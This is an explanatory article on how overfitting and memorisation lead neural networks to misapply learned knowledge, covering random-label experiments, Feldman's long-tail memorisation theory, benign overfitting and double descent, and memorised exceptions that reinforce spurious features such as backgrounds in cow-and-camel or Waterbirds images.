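# Overfitting and memorisation as sources of misapplied knowledge in neural networks

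## What overfitting and memorisation are, and how they misapply knowledge

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure runs the network on many examples and adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the right answers, without anyone writing down rules for telling a cat from a dog or continuing a sentence. The network may have learned a pattern that also holds for inputs outside the training data, or its parameters may store the answers to particular examples.

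Generalisation is good performance on inputs that were not in the training data. Memorisation means getting a training example right only because that example was in the training data. Overfitting means fitting details of the training data in a way that worsens performance on new data. All three relate to misapplied knowledge, a common kind of error in which a network uses a learned answer, fact or method where it does not hold, or fails to use it where it does.

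### Training, testing and two kinds of new data

Image classification is the simplest case. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, holds 60,000 small colour pictures, each with one of ten labels such as "frog" or "truck". Researchers usually train on 50,000 of them and hold back the other 10,000. For each training picture, the network outputs a probability for every label. A formula called the loss measures, as a single number, how far those probabilities are from the correct label. An algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the loss. One pass through all the training pictures is called an epoch, and training often takes dozens of epochs.

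Training accuracy is the share of training pictures that the finished network gets right, and test accuracy is its share on the held-back pictures. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, so a network with 100% on the training pictures and 86% on the test pictures has a gap of 14 points. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the classical view of what controls this gap. On that view, a network family too limited to express the real pattern underfits and does badly on both sets of pictures, while a family flexible enough to fit anything also fits the noise as if it were part of the pattern, which widens the gap.

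The test works as intended only if the held-back pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. The pictures a network is later used on may come from a different source, and a difference between the kind of data used in training and the kind encountered later is called a distribution shift. In an example from Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, the training pictures show dogs in front of grass, and a later picture shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The right label is still "dog", but the picture is unlike anything in the training set. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a more severe case, in which networks that did well on test images from their own X-ray collection were then tested on other collections. The best network on one collection found only about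 one in a thousand of the cases it should have flagged on another. A small generalisation gap does not rule out such a failure, because both of its terms are measured on data from the same source.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that low error on the training data is weak evidence of learning. They replaced the true label of every CIFAR-10 training picture with one drawn at random from the ten classes, which left no rule connecting pictures to labels. They then trained standard networks on the relabelled pictures without changing the training settings.

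One of these networks had reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy on the true labels. When trained on random labels, it again reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about the same as guessing among ten labels. On ImageNet, which has nearly 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and classified 0.11% of the test photographs correctly. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks even fitted pictures made of random pixels.

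Neural networks can memorise their training data because they have so many parameters. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 as they prepared it, that is roughly 102,000 parameters, and their network had 1.65 million. A network that fits its training data perfectly may therefore have learned the task or only memorised the data.

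When training labels were a mixture of true and random ones, the networks fitted every label whatever the proportion, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. As long as some true labels were left, the same network learned the remaining pattern and memorised the exceptions. Fitting every training example exactly, including mislabelled ones, is called interpolation, and its effect on new data varies. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes benign cases, where the network is still right almost everywhere, from tempered ones, where the fit makes predictions noticeably worse, and catastrophic ones, where predictions away from the training points are wrong.

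Researchers still disagree about why overfitting in large networks is so often benign. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replied to Zhang and colleagues that much simpler models behave the same way. For example, a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, also fits noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and does reasonably well on test pictures. Wilson argues that a model can be flexible enough to fit anything and still favour simple solutions wherever those fit. Long-standing theorems then cap the error on new data at the training error plus a term that is smaller for networks that compress well. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that a single network's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. The theorems hold for any description language fixed in advance, but they give a useful cap only if the trained network happens to have a short description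 in that language. The theorems can therefore certify that a network will have low error on new data, but they don't fully explain why training so often produces such a network.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, studied how networks respond to new inputs after pure memorisation. They trained 20 networks on the same random CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the random starting parameters. By the end of training, all 20 gave the same answers on the training images. On unseen images, their predictions grew more confident as training went on, but accuracy stayed near chance and different networks gave different answers to the same image. Networks trained on true labels mostly agreed with one another. A classifier always outputs some label, and after pure memorisation its label for a new image is confident but depends on the network's random starting parameters.

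### A score for memorisation

Random labels force a network to memorise everything. Real datasets mix examples that a network could have worked out from the others with examples that it could not, so researchers need a measure for single examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, supplied the one now in common use. Take a training procedure A, a dataset S, and the i-th example in it, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ. Then

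mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S without example i]

where h is the trained network and the probabilities run over the randomness of training. Suppose 100 networks train on a dataset that includes a blurred photograph of a heron, and 95 of them label it correctly. Another 100 train on the same dataset without the photograph, and 20 get it right. The memorisation score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. An ordinary photograph of a pigeon might come out at 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, since the other pigeons already teach the network what it needs.

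Over random draws of the dataset, the expected average score equals the expected generalisation gap. The left-hand probability, averaged over all the training examples, is the training accuracy. The right-hand probability averages to the accuracy on new data, because the missing example is new to the network and comes from the same source as the rest. (This is the accuracy of a network trained on one example fewer, which hardly matters in a large dataset.) The CIFAR-10 figures of Zhang and colleagues therefore give an average score of roughly 0.14 on true labels and 0.90 on random ones.

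Memorisation and overfitting are different things, though some earlier work defined memorisation as the generalisation gap, a definition that the survey *SoK* (2023) calls dated. The gap is an average over examples, so it can't show how memorisation is distributed among them. A gap of 0.14 could mean that every example has a memorisation score of 0.14, or that about one in seven has a score near 1 and the rest have a score of 0. A network with a larger gap can also be the better one. A network with 100% training accuracy and 86% test accuracy has memorised more than one with 70% and 69%, but it is much better. Memorising can even raise accuracy on new data when a dataset has a long tail, meaning many rare kinds of example that together make up a large share of it.

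Memorisation can also begin before overfitting does. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained language models, which predict the next piece of a text, on artificial languages with known grammars. They counted a training string as memorised once the model predicted it better than a model trained without that string ever did. When the models were best at predicting new strings, and so had not yet begun to overfit, they had already memorised nearly all the training strings of a hard-to-predict language and a sizeable share of those of a more regular one. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also surveys evidence that overfitting does not cause memorisation.

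Calculating the score exactly takes a lot of computation, because the model must be retrained without each example in turn. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of image networks in scientific fields, tested only the 5% of training examples that are hardest to learn, on the assumption that memorisation is concentrated there. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) estimated scores for language models from 400 trained models. In its collection of news articles, 85% of the examples never scored above 0.2 during training, while a small group with high scores grew.

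### A table of sums and a rule for adding

Suppose one network has stored a table of sums and another has learned to add digit by digit. Both trained on 30 + 45 = 75 and thousands of other pairs, and both have a training accuracy of 100%. They differ on 31 + 46, which was not in the training data. The second network adds 1 and 6, then 3 and 4, and produces 77. The first has no entry for this pair but must still output something, perhaps the 75 from a similar-looking problem or an arbitrary number.

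A correct answer on a training pair does not show which network produced it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of calculating 2 to the power of 100. A language model may have seen the answer in training, but it may also be able to do the arithmetic, so reproducing a training text does not in itself prove memorisation. The score accounts for such cases because it is near zero when the model would have got the answer anyway.

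Storing a table also takes up a model's parameters. Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to generalise, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. The figure varies between models, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) got about 0.8 from a similar measurement on its own family of models. There are a million pairs of numbers below 1,000, and each sum takes at most 11 bits, so a full table would fill about 3 million parameters at 3.6 bits each, or 14 million at 0.8. Adding one digit to each number makes the table a hundred times longer but doesn't change the rule for addition. In some small experiments, a network first fits its training data with something like a table and switches to a rule only much later, in a sudden rise in test accuracy known as grokking.

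Calling a network that memorises a "table" is a simplification. If it stored each example in its own slot, the effort needed to memorise one would not depend on how many others there were. Attri and Guth found that this effort unexpectedly falls as examples are added. Their fitted curve implies that a network trained on random labels needs nearly 60 passes to reach 95% training accuracy on about 3,000 pictures, but 36 on the full 50,000. Unrelated examples make one another easier to memorise, though the experiment does not identify the mechanism.

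Networks also need to memorise some facts that no rule can produce. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) points out that no rule yields the capital of France, and that a model of English needs both the pattern that turns "jump" into "jumped" and the stored exception "went". It shows mathematically that a single network with enough spare capacity can hold both a rule and a set of arbitrary facts. The network misapplies this knowledge when it uses the rule where it needs a stored fact, or the reverse.

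### How knowledge goes astray

Neural networks misapply knowledge in three main ways: they give an old answer to a new problem, fail to retrieve a fact when the wording changes, or use a spurious feature as if it were the rule.

In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday; the solution is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the day of departure to Monday, so that the question only requires counting days. They removed the trick from 29 other riddles in the same way and gave both versions to nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning switched off. The models got 84.9% of the originals right and 50.7% of the altered versions. About nine in ten errors on the altered versions were clever reinterpretations that the question no longer called for.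 Some of these errors may come from the stored solution itself and others from a general tendency to treat anything that looks like a riddle as a trick question, and accuracy figures alone cannot separate the two.

A model can also fail to use knowledge where it does apply. Suppose a model has trained on the sentence "The architect of the Calder Bridge is Ines Moreau", an invented fact, and can complete it correctly. It may still be unable to say what Ines Moreau designed. Fascendini and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often failed to learn "B is A". A person who understood the sentence could recall the fact in either direction, but the model seems to tie it to the word order it saw in training.

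The remaining form concerns which features of the input a network uses. A core feature determines the right answer both in training and in use. In cancer detection, the shape of the cells in a tissue sample is a core feature. A spurious feature is correlated with the right answer in the training data but may not be elsewhere. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes how one could arise in a real collection of tissue images, where samples from one hospital have a pink cast and samples from another look more purple. If one hospital mostly screened healthy people and the other mostly treated the sick, a network could score well by telling pink from purple. Test images from the same two hospitals would have the same colours, so test accuracy would look excellent.

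Something similar may have happened with chest X-rays. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) used heat maps to see which parts of an image drove a network's diagnosis of a collapsed lung. One network relied heavily on the upper right lung, which is consistent with where collapsed lungs tended to appear in its training images. On another hospital's patients, it did worse than a network that drew on the whole image. Heat maps are indirect evidence, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

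A network can generalise from a spurious feature without memorising any training examples. If any single purple slide is removed from the training data, the network will still learn that purple means cancer and will still label that slide correctly, so the slide's memorisation score is close to zero.

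## When memorising examples helps a network on new inputs

Memorising a training example can improve a network's answers to new inputs that resemble it. Feldman argues that the main obstacle to learning from modern image and text datasets is a shortage of rare examples, rather than noise in the labels, as in the classical view. He also argues that an accurate network has to memorise many of the rare examples it gets.

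### Useful rarities and useless outliers

In a collection of animal photographs, the label "bird" covers many smaller groups, such as pigeons on pavements, gulls against the sky and herons in reeds. Feldman calls these groups subpopulations and treats the dataset as a mixture of them, each with its own frequency. They need not match categories a person would name, because they depend on how the learning algorithm represents the pictures. In a long-tailed dataset, a few subpopulations have many training examples each, while many have one or none.

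Suppose the training data contain a single photograph of a heron in reeds, and its label can't be inferred from the other photographs. The network can then label it correctly only by memorising it. How much this helps on new inputs depends on how common such photographs are. If they make up about one in n of all photographs, where n is the number of training examples, the memorised label will help with about one new input in every n. If the photograph is an outlier, such as a heron seen through a cracked lens, nothing like it may ever appear again, and memorising it gains nothing. These two cases can't be told apart from a single example, so a network that doesn't memorise outliers will also miss the rare examples that would have helped.

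Feldman gives an artificial example in which half of all inputs come from items with a frequency of 1/n each, and the other half from rarer items with a frequency of 1/n² each. With n = 50,000 training examples, roughly 9,000 of the more common items and 25,000 of the rarer ones would appear exactly once in the training data. Memorising one of the 9,000 gives the answer to one new input in 50,000, whereas memorising one of the 25,000 gives the answer to one in 2.5 billion. A learner given the frequencies could ignore the rarer items with almost no loss of accuracy. Without the frequencies, it has to memorise all 34,000 to get the benefit of the 9,000.

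### The cost of not memorising

Feldman turned this argument into a lower bound on error. His basic model has N separate items with correct labels. The learner knows the list of possible frequencies but not which item has which. On average,

error on new data ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (number of items seen once that the network gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen item and E is the average over items. The chance that an item of frequency α turns up exactly once in n draws is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of an item, given that it turned up once. That frequency is also the share of new inputs on which the network will be wrong if it has the item wrong. The bound simply adds up these costs. (The full theorem has similar terms for items seen twice or more.)

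In a Zipf distribution, a standard model of long-tailed data, the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 items and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are items that appear only once, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A network that failed to fit any of these items would lose 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 points of accuracy. With ten equally common labels, it would still guess a tenth of them correctly, so the loss is about 7 points. The best possible learner has an error of about 15%, because some items never appear in training, and not memorising the items that appear once would raise the error to about 22%.

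The loss is large only if many items have frequencies near 1/n. If every item is either common enough to appear dozens of times or has a frequency below 1/(2n²), the training data may still be full of items seen once. But Feldman shows that ignoring all of them then raises the error by at most 1/n, or 0.002 percentage points for 50,000 samples. The argument therefore does not apply to every dataset that contains oddities.

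If an item appears only once, the best policy is to memorise its given label as long as that label is still more likely to be right than any other, even though some labels memorised this way will be wrong. Replacing a fifth of all labels at random shrinks the bound on the extra error from not memorising by no more than a fifth. Memorising a wrong label can do harm when other examples show the right one, as with one mislabelled pigeon among thousands of correctly labelled ones.

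Limits on memorisation reduce accuracy most for small groups. Feldman considered a ten-label problem with 5,000 subpopulations and a learner whose memorisation scores cannot exceed 0.5. The limit lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points with 50,000 examples and 3.5 with 10,000. If a dataset combines two groups of those sizes, the smaller group loses more than twice as much accuracy as the larger one.

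### How one stored answer carries over to similar inputs

The basic model treats a new input as an exact repeat of a training item, which rarely happens with photographs. Feldman points out that one could alter any network to give wrong answers only on its training photographs, without changing its accuracy on new ones. Fitting a training photograph therefore helps on new photographs only if the stored answer also affects the network's answers to similar ones.

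He calls this condition coupling. It requires that the distribution of the network's answers on a training example that is the only one from its subpopulation differ by at most 1 − λ₁ from the distribution of its answers on random members of that subpopulation. The bound then still holds once τ₁ is multiplied by λ₁. When λ₁ is 1, the two distributions are the same, and the Zipf example still gives a loss of 7 points. When λ₁ is 0.5, the guaranteed loss is about 3.5 points, and when it is 0, memorising the example does not help on new inputs.

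Coupling clearly holds for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training example, if the subpopulations form separate clusters. Feldman also proves it for certain linear classifiers when the data have many dimensions and the subpopulations are nearly unrelated. For deep networks he argues only that it is likely, because their last layers behave somewhat like these two kinds of classifier.

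### Tests on real data

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for this carry-over in image networks. Computing exact memorisation scores would have taken millions of training runs, so they instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a different random 70% of the training images. Each image was in the training data of about 1,400 networks and missing from about 600, and the difference between the two groups' accuracy on that image estimates its memorisation score. The same 2,000 networks provide estimates for every training image and also show how much each one affects accuracy on each test image.

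About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. The highest-scoring images were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. When Feldman and Zhang removed these 32% and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. The difference is modest, but it goes against the classical view. If networks memorised mainly noise, removing the memorised images should have reduced accuracy less than removing random ones.

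Feldman and Zhang found more direct evidence by looking for memorised training images that raised a network's chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. In ImageNet they found 1,641 such pairs of training and test images. These involved 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of those test images were paired with only one training image. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, they found 1,015 pairs involving 888 test images. Removing the training images in those pairs lowered overall test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 linked test images, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. As the theory predicts, memorising these training images had helped with a few similar pictures and hardly affected the rest.

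Some of the links between training and test images are artefacts, because in the strongest links the test image was almost always a near-copy of the training image or came from the same series of photographs. More than 80% of the links were weaker, and most of those joined similar-looking images from different series.

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, ran similar tests on three language tasks. The most memorised film reviews were those whose wording went against their label. On average, 36% of the phrases in the most memorised negative reviews were positive, compared with 23% in all negative reviews. On all three tasks, removing the most memorised examples lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

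Methods that protect privacy by limiting the effect of any single training example provide indirect evidence that memorising helps. Feldman cites networks trained this way that reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8% for the same networks with ordinary training. On handwritten digits, which vary much less, the figures were 98% and 99.2%. Private training also adds noise, so the lack of memorisation may not explain the whole difference.

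### What happens when training discourages memorisation

Removing an example also removes anything general that a network might have learned from it. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, kept all the examples and made them harder to memorise. They also gave each training image a random label, and trained an extra output to predict that label from the network's internal representation of the image. Because the random label is unrelated to what the image shows, the extra output can predict it reliably only if the representation contains details specific to that image. On ImageNet, it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, although the rest of the network had trained only on the true labels. Becker and colleagues then penalised the network whenever the extra output predicted a random label correctly.

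The penalty raised test accuracy on the full ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100. Part of that drop came from near-copies of training images in the CIFAR-100 test set, which a network can classify more easily if it has memorised the originals. Accuracy fell less on a version of the test set without them. When Becker and colleagues trained on smaller portions of ImageNet, the penalty no longer helped. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, networks trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, and for larger classes the penalty helped only sometimes.

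These results support the long-tail argument when examples are scarce but show its limits when they are plentiful. They don't show that ImageNet networks would do best without any memorisation. The 1.5-point gain came from a penalty on the last layer only, and with that penalty the random labels became easier to predict from several earlier layers. When the researchers penalised all twelve layers, memorisation fell throughout the network but test accuracy didn't improve.

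The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) concludes that memorising rare examples improves accuracy when few labels are wrong and may reduce it when many are. It also cautions that some theoretical settings that require memorisation may not resemble typical datasets.

Near-copies also complicate the memorisation score. If a dataset contains two near-identical photographs, a network trained without one can still learn the label from the other, so neither gets a high score even if the network has memorised both. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) measured this effect with artificial near-copies. It used a related measure, which can exceed 1, of an example's influence on how the model handles that same example. This influence was 1.410 for unique records and 0.495 for records with near-copies, yet the records with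 near-copies could still be easier to extract from the model. The 32% figure for ImageNet may therefore understate how much the networks had stored.

### Combining memorised pieces

In the examples so far, a memorised answer helps with an input that closely resembles the stored one. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, showed that it can also help with new combinations. Their networks saw three small images at a time and had to add the numbers the images represented. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from other alphabets, each assigned an arbitrary value from 0 to 9 and shown exactly once in training. The test inputs combined two of these characters, and no training input did.

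A network that processed each image separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18. A strong penalty on large parameters, which prevented memorisation, raised its training loss only slightly, from 0.0004 to 0.02, but raised its test loss to 2.87. A network that mixed the three images from the first layer had a test loss of about 23 with or without the penalty, even though it fitted its training data. Memorised values therefore helped with new sums only when the network processed the images separately. The test reused the same ten character images, so it shows that networks can recombine stored values, but not that they would recognise the characters in someone else's handwriting.

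### When fitting noise does no harm

Researchers have also asked why fitting noisy labels exactly so often does little damage. In *Benign overfitting in linear regression* (2020), Bartlett, Long and colleagues studied models that predict a number from a weighted sum of features. When many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, standard training picks the one with the smallest weights overall. They proved that this fit can predict almost as well as any, but only if the data vary in far more unimportant directions than there are training examples.

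Memorising errors in the labels does less harm to new predictions when a model has many more spare features than training examples, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model has 100 training examples whose labels are each off by about 1, and 10,000 spare features with random values unrelated to the right answer. It can fit the error in one label by changing the weight on each spare feature by about 1/10,000. The effects of these changes add up to 1 for that example but mostly cancel out for a new input. All 100 corrections together shift a new prediction by only about 0.1. With just 110 spare features, the model can still fit every label, but the weight changes have to be much larger and shift a new prediction by about 3.

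A later review by Bartlett and colleagues, which Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, describes the fitted function as the sum of a simple part and a spiky part. The simple part does the predicting, and the spiky part fits the noise in each example but barely affects predictions on other inputs.

The calculation also helps to explain double descent. As a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, as the classical view predicts. The error peaks near the size at which the model can only just fit its training data, and then falls again. A model near the peak has few ways to fit the noise, so fitting it distorts the model's other predictions, whereas a much larger model can fit the noise with little effect on them. Sterkenburg and colleagues credit Belkin and colleagues with describing this curve in 2019, for neural networks and several simpler methods. In *Deep double descent* (2021),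 Nakkiran and colleagues found it in modern image and language networks, most clearly when some labels were wrong. They also found that error could rise and fall again during training, and that adding training data sometimes made a network near the peak worse. For several of the simpler methods, later work recovered the classical curve by measuring model size differently, but Sterkenburg and colleagues note that this work did not address deep networks.

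Like Wilson, many researchers explain these results by a preference for simple solutions, a form of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that the classical theory concerns the simplicity of a whole family of models, whereas these explanations rely on the simplicity of a single fitted function, for example one with small weights. They consider three reasons why simple functions might suit the data: the world might be simple, people might collect and organise data in ways that create simple patterns, or the reason might differ from task to task.

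Noise that does little harm on average can still cause serious errors on particular inputs. Zhou and colleagues analysed a model with many rare features, again taking the fit with the smallest weights, which in their setting need not match every noisy label. The model's average error stays small if the common features appear often enough and nearly every training example contains at most one rare feature. But if a rare feature appears in only one training example, the model's estimate for that feature is off by roughly the noise in that example's label. When a new input combines several such features, the model's prediction includes the noise from each of them.

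### When a stored answer misleads

In benign interpolation, a stored answer is harmless because it affects almost nothing beyond its own example, whereas in the long-tail argument it is useful because it affects similar inputs. Affecting similar inputs should also produce wrong answers, though Feldman does not draw this conclusion. His model gives every member of a subpopulation the same label, so a correct label remains correct wherever it carries over within the group. A real network has no list of subpopulations, so it carries an answer over to inputs that are similar in its internal representation, and these may include inputs with a different right answer.

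Suppose the only banded snake in a training set is a scarlet kingsnake, labelled "harmless". Memorising this example will help the network classify other scarlet kingsnakes. But the venomous coral snakes of the United States have red, yellow and black bands too, in a different order. Unless the network has learned that the order matters, it is likely to label coral snakes harmless because they also resemble the memorised example.

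Feldman and Zhang would not have found such cases, because they looked only for pairs in which the images shared a label and the training image raised accuracy. Their 1,641 pairs show that stored answers carry over to new inputs in real networks, but not how often this misleads. Whether memorising helps or hurts depends on how often similar inputs share an answer. In test data from the same source as the training data they usually do, so memorising tends to raise test accuracy. When researchers alter familiar questions so that the usual answer is wrong, as with the riddle of the cowboy who now leaves on Monday, carrying over the stored answer lowers accuracy.

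## How memorised exceptions keep a network from learning the rule

A memorised example can do harm even if its answer doesn't carry over to any other input. If a network has learned a spurious feature and then memorises the training examples that contradict it, no error remains to push it towards the core feature. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) develop this explanation in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* for a network that has to tell cows from camels.

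### Cows on grass and camels on sand

Suppose a network trains on 1,000 photographs, and in 90% of them the animal stands on its usual background. That gives 450 cows on grass, 450 camels on sand and 100 exceptions, half of them cows on sand and half camels on grass. In the model of Bayat and colleagues, each photograph has three parts:

x = (x_y, γx_a, ε)

The core feature x_y stands for the animal and is close to +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The spurious feature x_a stands for the background and is close to +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The last part, ε, is a list of d random numbers representing details that vary between photographs, such as the shape of a cloud. Bayat and colleagues set γ, the strength of the background signal, to 5, which makes the background easier to learn than the animal. In the test data, both animals appear equally often on both backgrounds.

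A linear model multiplies each part of the input by a weight and adds up the results, and a positive total means "cow". During training, each photograph changes the weights in proportion to its error. The errors are all equal at the start. All 1,000 photographs move the animal's weight in the same direction, while 900 move the background's weight one way and 100 move it the other, leaving a net 800, or 0.8 of the total. The background is also 5 times as strong as the animal, which increases both the changes to its weight and the input that the weight multiplies. The background's part of the score therefore grows 5 × 5 × 0.8 = 20 times as fast as the animal's. The model soon gets the 900 typical photographs right and the 100 exceptions wrong.

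Suppose the animal now contributes 1 point to the score and the background 3. A cow on grass scores 1 + 3 = 4, so the model correctly labels it a cow, but a cow on sand scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the model labels it a camel. If the photographs have no individual details, the model can fit the cow on sand only by making the animal count for more than the background. Training continues until it does, and the model then also labels new cows on sand correctly.

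The model can also fit the exception by adjusting the weights on ε, the individual details, to match this one photograph. This adds 4 points to the photograph's score and almost nothing to any other. The cow on sand now scores 1 − 3 + 4 = 2, which is correct. Once the model has done this for all 100 exceptions, its training accuracy is 100% and hardly any error is left to raise the weight on the animal. A new cow on sand has different details, so it still scores about −2. Unlike the useful rare examples in Feldman's theory, these memorised exceptions don't help with any new photograph.

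### What the theorem covers

Bayat and colleagues proved a version of this for linear models that minimise the average loss plus a small penalty on large weights. Training accuracy approaches 100% whether or not the photographs contain individual details. On new data, the model's answers almost always follow the animal when those details are absent, but almost always follow the background when they are present. In the second case, the model gets typical photographs right and exceptions wrong, so its accuracy on the balanced test data is 50%.

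The theorem requires the number of examples n to grow without limit and the penalty to shrink towards zero, but more slowly than 1/√n. More than 50.1% of the training photographs must have the usual background. The result for individual details has two further conditions:

- d must be much larger than log n, so that the details of different photographs are nearly unrelated and memorising one hardly affects the others.
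- γ must be much larger than σ√(d/m), where σ is the size of the random details and m is the number of typical photographs. The model then learns the background before the details.

The theorem doesn't directly cover deep networks, because a linear model receives the animal and the background as ready-made features, whereas a deep network has to construct them from pixels. The theorem also assumes that every label is correct. In a separate experiment with noisy labels, Bayat and colleagues found that a model without details specific to individual examples did worst, because it had to bend its whole prediction curve to pass through the noisy points. When the details were faint, the model fitted the noisy points with little harm to its other predictions. When they were ten times stronger, it learned the right curve only partly.

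The theorem treats the details of a new photograph as unrelated to those of any training photograph. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, studied what happens when a detail reappears. Their spurious features have no correlation with the label, so a model can link the two only by memorising examples. In their experiments they surrounded each training image with its own border of random noise, and then showed the trained network the border alone. For models that fit all their training data by adjusting one layer of weights, they proved that

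effect of a training example on another input = effect on the example itself × feature alignment

Adding an example to the training data changes the model's output, and the size of this effect on the example itself is closely related to the example's memorisation score. Feature alignment measures how similar two inputs are in the model's features, given the rest of the training data, and it is 1 for identical inputs. In two simplified models of neural networks, the alignment between an image and its border alone settles at a fixed positive value. Memorising an image of a cow on sand beside a fence post could therefore shift the model's output towards "cow" for a camel beside the same post. Bombari and Mondelli also proved that this effect weakens as the model generalises better.

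### Why a larger network can do worse

Bayat and colleagues adapted their model partly from *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), which tested networks of different sizes on two now-standard image collections. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Of these, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water, while only 184 show landbirds on water and 56 show waterbirds on land. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, which the network must sort into blond and not blond. Gender is the spurious feature, since only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men. Researchers measure accuracy separately for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report the lowest as the worst-group accuracy.

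Sagawa and colleagues gave the small groups extra weight in the loss, so that every group counted equally. On CelebA, their smallest network misclassified 25.6% of test images in the worst group. Larger networks fitted all the training images but misclassified more than 60% of test images in the worst group, even though their average accuracy was better.

Sagawa and colleagues explain that training favours solutions with small weights, and each memorised example makes the weights larger. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 photographs, the background predicts the correct label in all but 100, and the animal is too blurred to recognise in 200. A network that relies on the animal has to memorise those 200, while one that relies on the background has to memorise only the 100 exceptions, so the background solution has smaller weights. Sagawa and colleagues proved this for a linear model in which the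 core feature (here, the animal) is much noisier than the spurious one (the background). In the model of Bayat and colleagues, the core feature is reliable but weak. A network too small to memorise the exceptions has to find a feature that works for every group, provided the exceptions count enough in the loss.

On this account, removing typical examples should help, because a network that relies on the core feature then has fewer examples to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues discarded images at random until every group was as small as the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA. A large network trained on these images misclassified only 15.1% of the worst group. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) achieved a similar result without group labels. They kept a tenth of Waterbirds, favouring images whose background didn't predict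 the label, and raised worst-group accuracy from 81.2% to 91.9% with otherwise ordinary training.

Sagawa and colleagues also found that without the extra weight on small groups, networks of every size did badly on the worst group. A network that can't memorise the exceptions may get them wrong because they are too few to affect the average loss much. Memorisation therefore can't be the only reason ordinary training does badly on small groups.

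### Training against the background

Bayat and colleagues propose memorisation-aware training as a remedy, which changes the loss so that relying on the background no longer reduces it. They first train two auxiliary networks, each on a random half of the data, in a way that encourages reliance on easy features. Each network then makes predictions for the photographs in the other half, which it can't have memorised because it did not train on them.

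In the cow and camel example, the auxiliary networks would label photographs by their background. Of the photographs they label "camel", 90% show camels, so every photograph with sand gets probabilities of 0.9 for "camel" and 0.1 for "cow". While the main network trains, the method adds the logarithms of these probabilities to its scores before calculating the loss. This raises the score for "camel" relative to "cow" by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, on every photograph with sand.

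At the start of training, each of the 900 typical photographs now has an error of 0.1, and each of the 100 exceptions has an error of 0.9. The typical photographs push the background's weight one way by 900 × 0.1 = 90, and the exceptions push it the other way by 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the pushes cancel out. All 1,000 photographs still push the animal's weight the same way. After training, the main network works without the head start.

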